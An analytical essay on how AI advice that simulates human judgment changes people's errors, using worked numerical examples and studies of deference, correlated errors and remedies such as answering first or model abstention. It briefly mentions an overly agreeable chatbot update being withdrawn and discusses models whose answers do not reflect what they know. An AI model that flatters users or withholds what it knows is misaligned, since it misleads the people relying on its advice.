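Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a monoculture uses less information. Separate evaluators notice different things about a candidate, while a single algorithm of the same quality provides only one assessment of each candidate. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each candidate's quality. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate.

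A shared source may also stop people from learning. Suppose the better of two treatments for back pain happens to fail its first few patients. If everyone consults the same record of results, they may all give it up and never find out that it works. If five groups keep separate records and each independently has a 20% chance of giving it up, all five do so only about 0.03% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove a less extreme version of this result, in which all groups start from the same early results. If people always choose the option with the better record so far, over a long enough period they are more likely to miss the better option with a single shared record than with separate records. Real platforms avoid some of this loss by experimenting, and some users will always ignore the advice.

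Both results favor separate sources, provided the shared algorithm is only as accurate as each alternative. Human-level advice meets this condition by definition, because the model is right as often as each human advisor it replaces. Society therefore loses the variety of many advisors without gaining accuracy. If the model instead gave the most accurate answers it could, the extra accuracy could easily be worth more than the variety.

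The more human advisors' errors overlap, the less is lost when a shared algorithm replaces those advisors. Hedden and Raghavan note that hiring managers share biases, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating people with foreign accents.

An ensemble, which combines many judgments into one, could remove the objection. In the hiring simulations, a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' estimates did slightly better than separate rankings, because every firm used everyone's information. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical. Building an ensemble of hiring managers would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

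A human simulator is already a partial ensemble, since it learns from many evaluators. In the example of easier and harder questions, its answer matches a majority vote of the 1,000 human advisors. But it pools only what the evaluators could see, which leaves out what a family doctor knows about a particular patient. It also loses the minority's answers. On a harder question, 400 of the 1,000 human advisors would have given the right answer, and their clients' better results might eventually have shown the other advisors their mistake. With the simulator, every client gets the wrong answer, so there are no better results to compare against.

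Training several models on the same data may not bring the minority back. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when one dataset can produce several accurate models that don't all fail on the same person. Repeated training helps if the failure comes from chance in the training process, but not much if the data contain nobody like that person. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't help if every evaluator had labeled such cases wrongly.

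### One source is easier to correct

One advantage of a shared source is that its mistakes are easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan point out that investigators can trace a bad pattern more easily to one algorithm that produces all the decisions than to many algorithms that interact. The developer can then correct the mistake for everyone at once, much faster than anyone could correct 1,000 doctors. OpenAI did this when it withdrew its overly agreeable GPT-4o update.

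Correcting a shared mistake quickly can greatly reduce the number of people it reaches. Suppose the 1,000 people with the question about medicines ask it evenly over ten weeks, and the developer corrects any wrong answer after two weeks. A mistake then reaches 200 people instead of 1,000, and the expected number of wrong answers falls from 50 to 10. If human advisors made the same number of mistakes separately, someone would have to find each mistake.

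The developer has to notice a mistake before correcting it. People will soon report a medicine that makes them ill within an hour. They are much less likely to report wrong advice that agrees with what they and their doctors already believe, which is the kind a human simulator gives. A single source therefore helps most with mistakes that have quick and obvious results, and least with errors that people already share.

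### Have AI errors spread into human forecasts?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for errors that models share and for signs that people had adopted them. The data came from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

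With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three models is little better than asking one. Spiro estimates that the three are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, and the usual formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), gives about 1.2. For comparison, Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters.

That comparison may be misleading. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so both forecasters' errors include the same outcome. Two people who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither had copied the other or made an avoidable mistake. Some of the 0.77 must therefore come from the unpredictability of the events. Spiro didn't calculate the same figure for individual Metaculus forecasters on these questions.

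To test whether the models had influenced people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but they also moved toward the truth. Once Spiro adjusted for that, the community had moved only about 0.2 percentage points toward the models for every 10 points that separated them, and chance could easily explain this (95% confidence interval, 0.3 points away to 0.7 points toward).

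This is weak evidence that no errors spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Its later forecasts came from the first months after ChatGPT's launch, when fewer people used such models and the ones it tested had not yet been released. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, so they had less reason to defer to a model than a patient or a tenant would.

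Spiro also compared the errors by topic. Before ChatGPT, the models and the community tended to overestimate the same kinds of event, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points on average. Spiro concludes that the models inherited existing human biases, as one would expect of a human simulator. After ChatGPT's launch the resemblance disappeared, whereas it would have grown if the models' errors were spreading to people. But a correlation across five topics is very uncertain, and chance could easily have produced the change.

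*Smart Alone, Blind Together* reports that in an older forecasting tournament, three forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were all wrong together 1.21 times as often as three from different teams. Forecasters who shared only their training were no more likely to be wrong together than those who had received different training. The teams may not have been assigned at random, so teammates could have been alike from the start. If seeing the same forecasts was the cause, a chatbot that many forecasters consult could have the same effect.

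## How do the gains and losses add up?

Deference, wider reach and lost checks can have opposing effects, so the net result depends on the size of each. The following example combines all three, using invented numbers.

People face 1,000 decisions, each with two possible answers. Any advisor, human or AI, is right 80% of the time, and people deciding alone are right 60% of the time. At first, they get human advice on 200 of the decisions. They follow it half the time, whether or not it is right, and otherwise rely on their own judgment. They make 20 errors on the 100 decisions where they follow the advice and 40 on the 100 where they don't. A later check catches half of these 60 errors, leaving 30. On the other 800 decisions, people have no advisor and make 320 errors, for a total of 350.

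A model then replaces the human advisors. It is free to use, so people consult it on 800 decisions, the same 200 as before plus 600 new ones. They follow it 80% of the time, and nobody checks the result. They make 128 errors when they follow it and 64 when they rely on their own judgment. The 200 decisions still made without advice add 80 errors, for a total of 272, which is 78 fewer than before.

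The 80% is the accuracy of the advice people receive, which can be much lower than the model's test score. Bean and colleagues found such a gap when users left out important symptoms.

### Who gains and who loses

| Decisions | Errors before | Errors with the model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 that had a human advisor | 30 | 48 | +18 |
| 600 that get advice for the first time | 240 | 144 | −96 |
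| 200 that still get no advice | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Total | 350 | 272 | −78 |

The people who had human advisors do worse because they lose the check. They also defer more, which helps them because the model is more accurate than they are. If the check had stayed in place, greater deference would have reduced their errors from 30 to 24. Losing the check doubles the 24 to 48. Counting the lost check first changes the size of each effect but not its direction, with errors rising from 30 to 60 and greater deference then reducing them to 48.

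Whether the model does harm here depends partly on the definition of harm. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) compares two definitions used in medical statistics. A treatment does counterfactual harm if anyone ends up worse off than they would have been with the usual treatment, and interventionist harm if the average outcome is worse. The model does counterfactual harm even to some of the people who get advice for the first time. If their errors are independent of the model's, it corrects about 154 of their wrong answers but also leads them to abandon about 58 right ones.

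Any advisor who is sometimes wrong will do some counterfactual harm, meaning that some people will end up worse off than they would have under another option. Trying to minimize this harm can produce circular rankings. In Sawant and Stensrud's invented example of tuberculosis treatments, comparing how many patients would end up worse off favors strong antibiotics over no treatment, weak antibiotics over strong ones, and no treatment over weak ones. Minimizing counterfactual harm is therefore a poor way to choose between a human advisor, a model and no advice. Comparing average outcomes avoids this circularity, and researchers can still detect a loss to one group by calculating that group's average separately.

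### When people were already good at the new questions

Now suppose everything stays the same except that people deciding alone would get the 600 new questions right 85% of the time instead of 60%. These questions might be about everyday matters that people know well and ask about only because the model is there.

On these questions, people made 90 errors alone and make 114 with the model. The group that lost its human advisors still makes 48 errors instead of 30, and there are still 80 errors in the 200 decisions made without advice. Total errors therefore rise from 200 to 242. They would have risen to 218 even if the check had stayed in place.

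The model increases total errors if people would get more than about 76% of the new questions right on their own. This break-even point is slightly below the model's own accuracy of 80% because the gains on the new questions also have to offset the 18 errors added elsewhere.

Greater deference has little effect on this result. If people followed the model only half the time, as they did with human advisors, they would make 245 errors instead of 242, with 9 fewer on the new questions but 12 more on the questions that used to go to human advisors. So even if people defer to a model no more than to a person, as the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues might suggest, lost checks and unnecessary consultations can still add risk.

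In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish between losses from following advice too often or too rarely overall and losses from following it in the wrong cases. In the example, people follow the model's advice 80% of the time, which is too low when they are right only 60% of the time alone. If they always followed it on the 800 advised decisions, they would make 160 errors instead of 192. On new questions that people get right 85% of the time alone, following the advice 80% of the time is far too much, and they would do best to ignore it. A general campaign to make people trust AI more, or less, would therefore help some people and hurt others.

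### Adding a model that reports what it knows

Suppose that a model would be right 95% of the time if its answers reflected the information it has. Suppose also that people would consult it, follow its advice and leave that advice unchecked just as they do with the human-level model.

| | New questions people get 60% right alone | New questions people get 85% right alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before any model | 350 | 200 |
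| Errors with the human-level model | 272 | 242 |
| Errors with the model that reports what it knows | 176 | 146 |
| Forgone benefit | 96 | 96 |
| Added risk | −78 | +42 |

The forgone benefit is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on how well people do alone. It is the number of advised decisions, times the share on which people follow the advice, times the difference in accuracy, or 800 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 96. It would grow if people asked the model more questions or followed its advice more often.

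The added risk does depend on how well people did alone. In the left-hand column, it is negative, so people are better off overall with the human-level model and would be better off still with the more honest one. In the right-hand column, the 96 errors that the more honest model would remove include the 42 extra errors and 54 others.

The example also shows how accurate a model must be to avoid adding errors. With the same use and no checks, the total number of errors doesn't change if the model is right about 68% of the time when people are bad at the new questions, or about 87% when they are good at them. For people who had human advisors, the model must be right about 91% of the time, because they need a much better advisor to make up for losing the check.

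It isn't certain that anyone can build the more honest model. Friedl and colleagues showed that training on human judgments doesn't guarantee one. Solving that problem would prevent the 96 errors, but a developer may not be able to avoid them today.

### If people can tell good advice from bad

People in the example follow right and wrong advice equally often. Real people are somewhat more selective, which could reverse the rise from 200 to 242. The total would fall below 200 if, when they disagreed with the model, people still accepted 80% of its right answers but fewer than about 47% of its wrong ones. This calculation, like the others below on selective users, assumes that the errors of people and advisors are independent. A human simulator would make many of the same errors as the people it advises, so there would be fewer disagreements in which good judgment could help.

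Experiments suggest that people aren't that selective. In Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, participants accepted nearly two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers. If people in the example responded to human advisors and to the model as those participants did, errors would still fall when people are bad at the new questions, from 343 to 261, and still rise when they are good at them, from 193 to 223.

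*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found much less deference in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. If people in the example treated the model this way, and the starting totals stayed at 350 and 200, the new totals would be about 332 and 229. People who were good at the new questions would make 86 errors instead of 90, even though the model is less accurate than they are. But those who had human advisors would make 63 errors instead of 30, because they would often ignore good advice and would no longer have a check.

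It may be easier to change how often people follow advice than how well they judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from a model that was right on 75% of trials. The share of trials on which people correctly accepted or rejected the advice ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, below the 75% they would have reached by always following it. People did better with some presentations because they followed the model more often, not because they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Overall, they followed about 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the incorrect advice.

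### If some decisions matter more

The example counts every error equally, but people may hire professionals mainly for decisions with a lot at stake. If an error on one of the 200 decisions that had human advisors does more than about 5.3 times as much harm as an error on a new question, the 18 extra errors do more harm than the 96 avoided errors would have done, and the apparent gain of 78 becomes a loss.

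That is possible if most of the new questions are trivial, but many aren't. Anthropic examined about 639,000 conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026 and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, the questions included medication doses, infant care and routes to immigration, and some users said they couldn't afford professional help. For those users, good advice on a new question could matter as much as advice on anything a paid advisor handles.

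Differences in how serious the mistakes are could also outweigh the rise of 42 errors. On the new questions that people are good at, the model corrects about 58 wrong answers and replaces about 82 right answers with wrong ones. It does more good than harm overall if the mistakes it corrects are more than about 1.7 times as harmful as those it introduces. This could happen if people handle minor complaints well but mistake a heart attack for indigestion.

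### If the model makes different kinds of mistakes

Two advisors can be wrong equally often while one makes worse mistakes. If the errors people make by following the model are more than about 1.6 times as severe as other errors, harm increases despite the fall from 350 to 272. If they are less than about two-thirds as severe, harm decreases despite the rise from 200 to 242. A perfect human simulator would make the same kinds of mistakes as people, but real models can make different ones.

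Medical models seem to err toward recommending too much care. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most of the language models did about as well as physicians on the basic cases but were more likely to recommend unnecessary care. Unnecessary care is often less serious than a missed illness, though needless tests and visits have costs and risks.

A field experiment covering more than 10,000 visits to a large Chinese hospital shows why it can be hard to tell which mistakes are worse. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot nearly always attached warnings to advice about antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Access to it reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic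 test by 2.7 points, from 23%. The researchers don't say whether patients were better off overall. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful.

Doing nothing can also be a serious mistake. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had specialists rate possible actions in 100 cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Following the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. If people without advice often do nothing, the example may understate how much harm the model prevents. But a physician had thought each case worth a specialist's attention, so doing nothing was probably more dangerous in these cases than it is for most questions people ask a chatbot.

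### If checking is expensive

The example also leaves out the time, and perhaps the fees, saved by dropping the check on 200 decisions. Those savings outweigh the 42 extra errors if a check costs more than about a fifth as much as an average error.

People may therefore have good reason to stop checking even when their decisions get worse. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model of a rational doctor who can order costly tests. Treatment has a value of 3 for patients with severe disease (10% of patients), 1 for those with mild disease (30%), and −3 for those it would harm (60%). Without AI, the doctor orders tests and achieves an average benefit of about 0.36 per patient, at a testing cost of 0.24. With an AI that identifies every severe case without error, the doctor treats only those patients and orders no tests. The average benefit falls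 to 0.30 because patients with mild disease no longer get treatment, but this is still more than the 0.12 or so that remained after the cost of testing.

But they also prove that when there are only two possible states of the world, such as diseased and healthy, a rational person's decisions are never worse on average with AI advice than without it. This doesn't rule out the loss in the worked example, where people give up both a human advisor and a check, and follow advice without weighing it.

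### If many people make the same mistake

The example compares only average numbers of errors, but people who consult the same model can all be wrong at once. Suppose all 800 people who consult the model ask the same question and get the same answer. They would then make about 784 errors with a 20% chance and about 144 with an 80% chance, which still averages 272. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, as it might in a financial market, expected harm is about 14% higher than with the original average of 350 independent errors. Expected harm would therefore rise even though the average number of errors falls by 78, and it would rise further still in the case where the average increases by 42.

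## Can the added risk be removed while the advice is kept?

In the worked example, total errors rose from 200 to 242 because people followed the model on matters where their own judgment was more accurate and stopped checking. If a warning or a change of procedure could prevent this, the harm would come from the way people use advice and not from human-level accuracy itself. The benefit would still be forgone, since none of these measures makes a model's answers reflect what it has learned. A measure also has to be practical enough for people to adopt, or the added risk will remain.

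### Following less often or choosing better

An obvious remedy is to persuade people to follow the model less. In the break-even formula, this lowers both f_T and f_F, the shares of true and false advice that people adopt when they disagree with their advisor. If both fall by the same amount d, accuracy in disagreement cases changes by

(1 − 2q)·d

where q is the share of disagreements in which the advisor is right. When user and advisor are equally accurate, q is 0.5 and the change is zero, however large d is, because people lose one correction for every mistake they avoid. At q = 0.7, following the advice 10 percentage points less often costs 4 right answers in 100 disagreements.

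General skepticism therefore can't close the gap in Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, where people did worse with GPT-5's advice than with a human's at q = 0.5. Participants adopted GPT-5's true answers 15 points more often than its false ones, compared with 32 points for human advisors. Closing the gap requires widening that 15-point difference.

Some physicians already do about that well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians adopted a model's right answer in 64% of the cases where their own was wrong, and its wrong answer in 35% of the cases where their own was right. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported its answer. Judging the sources may have helped them decide when to adopt the model's answer, though these figures alone can't show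 that it did.

More information about how a model reached its answer doesn't necessarily help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and some people also saw the two separate assessments, an explanation, or both. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes people would have responded the same way to a less accurate model.

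| What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions (model 75% accurate) | Right decisions if the model were 50% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combined assessment only | 68% | 44% | 62% | 56% |
| With separate assessments | 72% | 36% | 63% | 54% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% | 56% |
| With both | 77% | 35% | 67% | 56% |

The extra agreement that came with the fuller displays helped because the model was right on three out of four cars. If the model had been right only half the time, the 5-point gain would have almost disappeared.

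Showing people the separate assessments had an effect only when the assessments agreed with each other, cutting the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%. Agreement was not evidence of accuracy here, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. People seem to have treated two outputs of one model as two opinions, much as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues counted the same X-ray twice.

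Such a display is easy for a developer to add, and people could easily mistake it for a safeguard. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about reliability, but they did not test that version in this experiment. Participants also did not give their own answer before seeing the advice, so some of those counted as following it would have made the same decision anyway.

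### A warning on each recommendation

A signal can help people choose only if it differs between good and bad advice. Seeing the correct answers would provide such a signal, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who saw them adjusted to the advisor's record. But a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. In the experiments on saying "I don't know", paying people for right answers made them only somewhat more careful.

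*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a signal that is available immediately. In this 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. A control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group saw two cues alongside them:

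- a line stating ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks, which was the same for every case
- a rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation, based on the average confidence of three models

The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the registration for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if their average confidence was 100%, and orange in between.

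Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the same team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors in half the recommendations lowered scores by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, the cues may have offset about half of that loss.

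The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong recommendations, so they don't show how physicians responded to each kind. If the cues made no difference on the three cases with right recommendations, they added about 15 points on the three with wrong ones. But they could also have raised scores by 20 points on the wrong ones and lowered them by 5 on the right ones, by making physicians doubt good advice. Half the recommendations in the trial were wrong. If only one in ten were wrong, this second pair of effects would lower the average score by 2.5 points.

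The trial also tested the two cues together. A benchmark figure that never changes can raise or lower overall trust, but it can't help physicians decide which recommendations to doubt. Any improvement in those decisions probably came from the traffic light.

This is a promising measure for ordinary clinics. It needs only three more model queries per recommendation and a few seconds of the physician's attention, and nobody has to know the right answer. It is less promising against a human simulator. The researchers planted errors that other models could plausibly detect. Models that learned from similar human judgments would tend not to flag a mistake that nearly all physicians make, so the light could be green when a warning would be most useful.

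### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People can also protect their own judgment by forming it before they see the model's answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with AI help. People who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more, even physicians, who were otherwise good at resisting wrong advice. Explanations shown first had a particularly strong effect on physicians.

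Order may matter more for AI than for human sources. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary had more influence on people's attitudes and purchase intentions when they read it before user reviews than when they read it after. The reviews had the same influence either way. This is one of the few results here that compare AI with people, and it suggests that showing AI advice later could remove deference that human advice wouldn't have caused. But a summary and a set of reviews differ in more than their source, and purchase intentions can't be scored as right or wrong.

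*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, is the best test of what is lost by making the change. They gave 70 American clinicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise.

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
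| Clinicians before seeing any AI output | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered first, after revising | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This AI scored well above the clinicians, so deferring to it was usually wise, and answering first may have made them miss out on some good advice. They would miss out on less by answering first if the model were only human-level.

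Answering first took about a minute longer per case, but this difference wasn't clear. Without the six clinicians who didn't always follow the procedure, the difference was clear, at about a minute and a half. Nearly all the clinicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, so the extra step doesn't seem to have put them off.

The AI can also copy the clinician. Clinicians who answered first then pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to ignore them in its own analysis. Everett and colleagues compared the two sets of diagnoses in 58 cases. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had been given them, and in 3% when it hadn't. Answering first therefore keeps the second opinion independent only if the user doesn't show that answer to the model.

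Hospital software could enforce both conditions by hiding the AI's output until the doctor has recorded a diagnosis and by sending the model only the patient's data. This would work without feedback on who was right. At home, nothing stops people from asking the chatbot straight away or from including their own guess in the question.

### Keeping the two judgments separate

A doctor who answers first still has to decide whether to accept the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that removes this decision. A person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and otherwise a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

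They compared this with showing people the AI's advice, using the ten datasets described earlier. They took answers that people had already given without AI and calculated the result for every possible pair of people, rather than assembling new teams. The separate judgments did better in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. When it correctly disagreed with the first person, the second person backed it 71% of the time, while people who saw the advice adopted it 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. The procedure accepted more of the AI's wrong answers, but it still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

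This gain would be much smaller with human-level advice, because most of it came from listening more to an AI that was usually right. The second person backed right answers 18 points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14 points for people who saw the advice. If the AI were right in half of the disagreements and these rates stayed the same, separate judgments would add only 2 right answers per 100 disagreements.

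Shared errors reduce the gain further. Suppose two people and an AI are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the procedure is right 78% of the time. With the earlier even mix of easy questions (95% right) and hard ones (45% right), each judge is still right 70% of the time, but the procedure is right only 71% of the time. On hard questions, the first person and the AI often agree on the wrong answer, so nobody calls the second person. When they disagree on a hard question, the second person is called but is wrong more often than right. In the two-reviewer formula, separate judgments remove the copying but don't change the correlation between unaided errors.

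In the earlier example of 90 easier and 10 harder questions, using a human simulator in the procedure raises overall accuracy from a typical person's 76% to 88%, because the simulator corrects slips. But accuracy on the 10 harder questions falls from 40% to 16%, because both people now have to resist the common mistake.

The main drawback is the extra labor. The procedure required a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, and the first person always has to work without help. A screening program that already has two radiologists read every scan could still save work this way. The results also depend heavily on who the second person is. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better when someone from the most accurate third broke the tie than when they saw the advice. When the tiebreaker came from the least accurate third, everyone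 did slightly worse than with the advice.

The procedure doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so delayed feedback is no obstacle. But real tiebreakers would probably know that a case was disputed, which might change how they judge it. The procedure also offers little to someone who asks a chatbot at night because nobody else is available.

### A model that sometimes declines to advise

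The measures so far are for a model that answers every question. A model could also decline to answer when its advice is likely to be poor, which would limit both its reach and people's deference to it.

Suppose the 80%-accurate model in the worked example withholds advice on one question in five, and would have been right on only half of those. It is then right on 87.5% of the questions it answers. If people handle the withheld questions as well as they handle other questions on their own, total errors fall from 242 to about 205, close to the 200 they made before they had the model. In the version where people are bad at the new questions, errors fall from 272 to about 259. The improvement would be smaller if the questions that are hard for the model are also hard for people, as they often will be.

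Users might trust such a model differently even when it does answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions. One group's AI always gave advice. The other group's AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. The researchers told this group that the AI gave advice only when it judged that this would help. Nobody learned which answers were right. Both groups then received advice on the last two decisions.

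| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who rated themselves highest on financial skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions. Letting the AI abstain made the self-rated experts more receptive, and they also reported less mental effort. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in trust more than it created new trust. Among experts whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised, but stayed fairly steady when it sometimes declined. For everyone else, the 5-point drop could be due to chance.

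The experiment shows that confident users may defer more to a model that sometimes gives no answer. It doesn't show that abstention helps people reject bad advice, because all the advice was right. More deference is useful if the model withholds its worst answers, but harmful if it withholds answers at random and users assume the rest are reliable. The self-rated experts were ordinary participants who scored in the top 30% on a short questionnaire, so trained professionals might react differently.

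A human simulator would probably abstain on the wrong questions. It would decline to answer when people disagree, because it could not confidently predict what its evaluators would say. It would still answer confidently when a taped photograph fools everyone, because the evaluators' answers would be easy to predict. To withhold those answers, a model would have to use its own information about the world, and its training may have failed to elicit that ability.

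Abstention works without feedback, but users lose every good answer the model withholds, and people with nobody else to ask lose the most. Wolczynski and colleagues cite studies in which users generally disliked refusals. A developer whose model declines one question in five may therefore lose users to a competitor whose model answers all of them.
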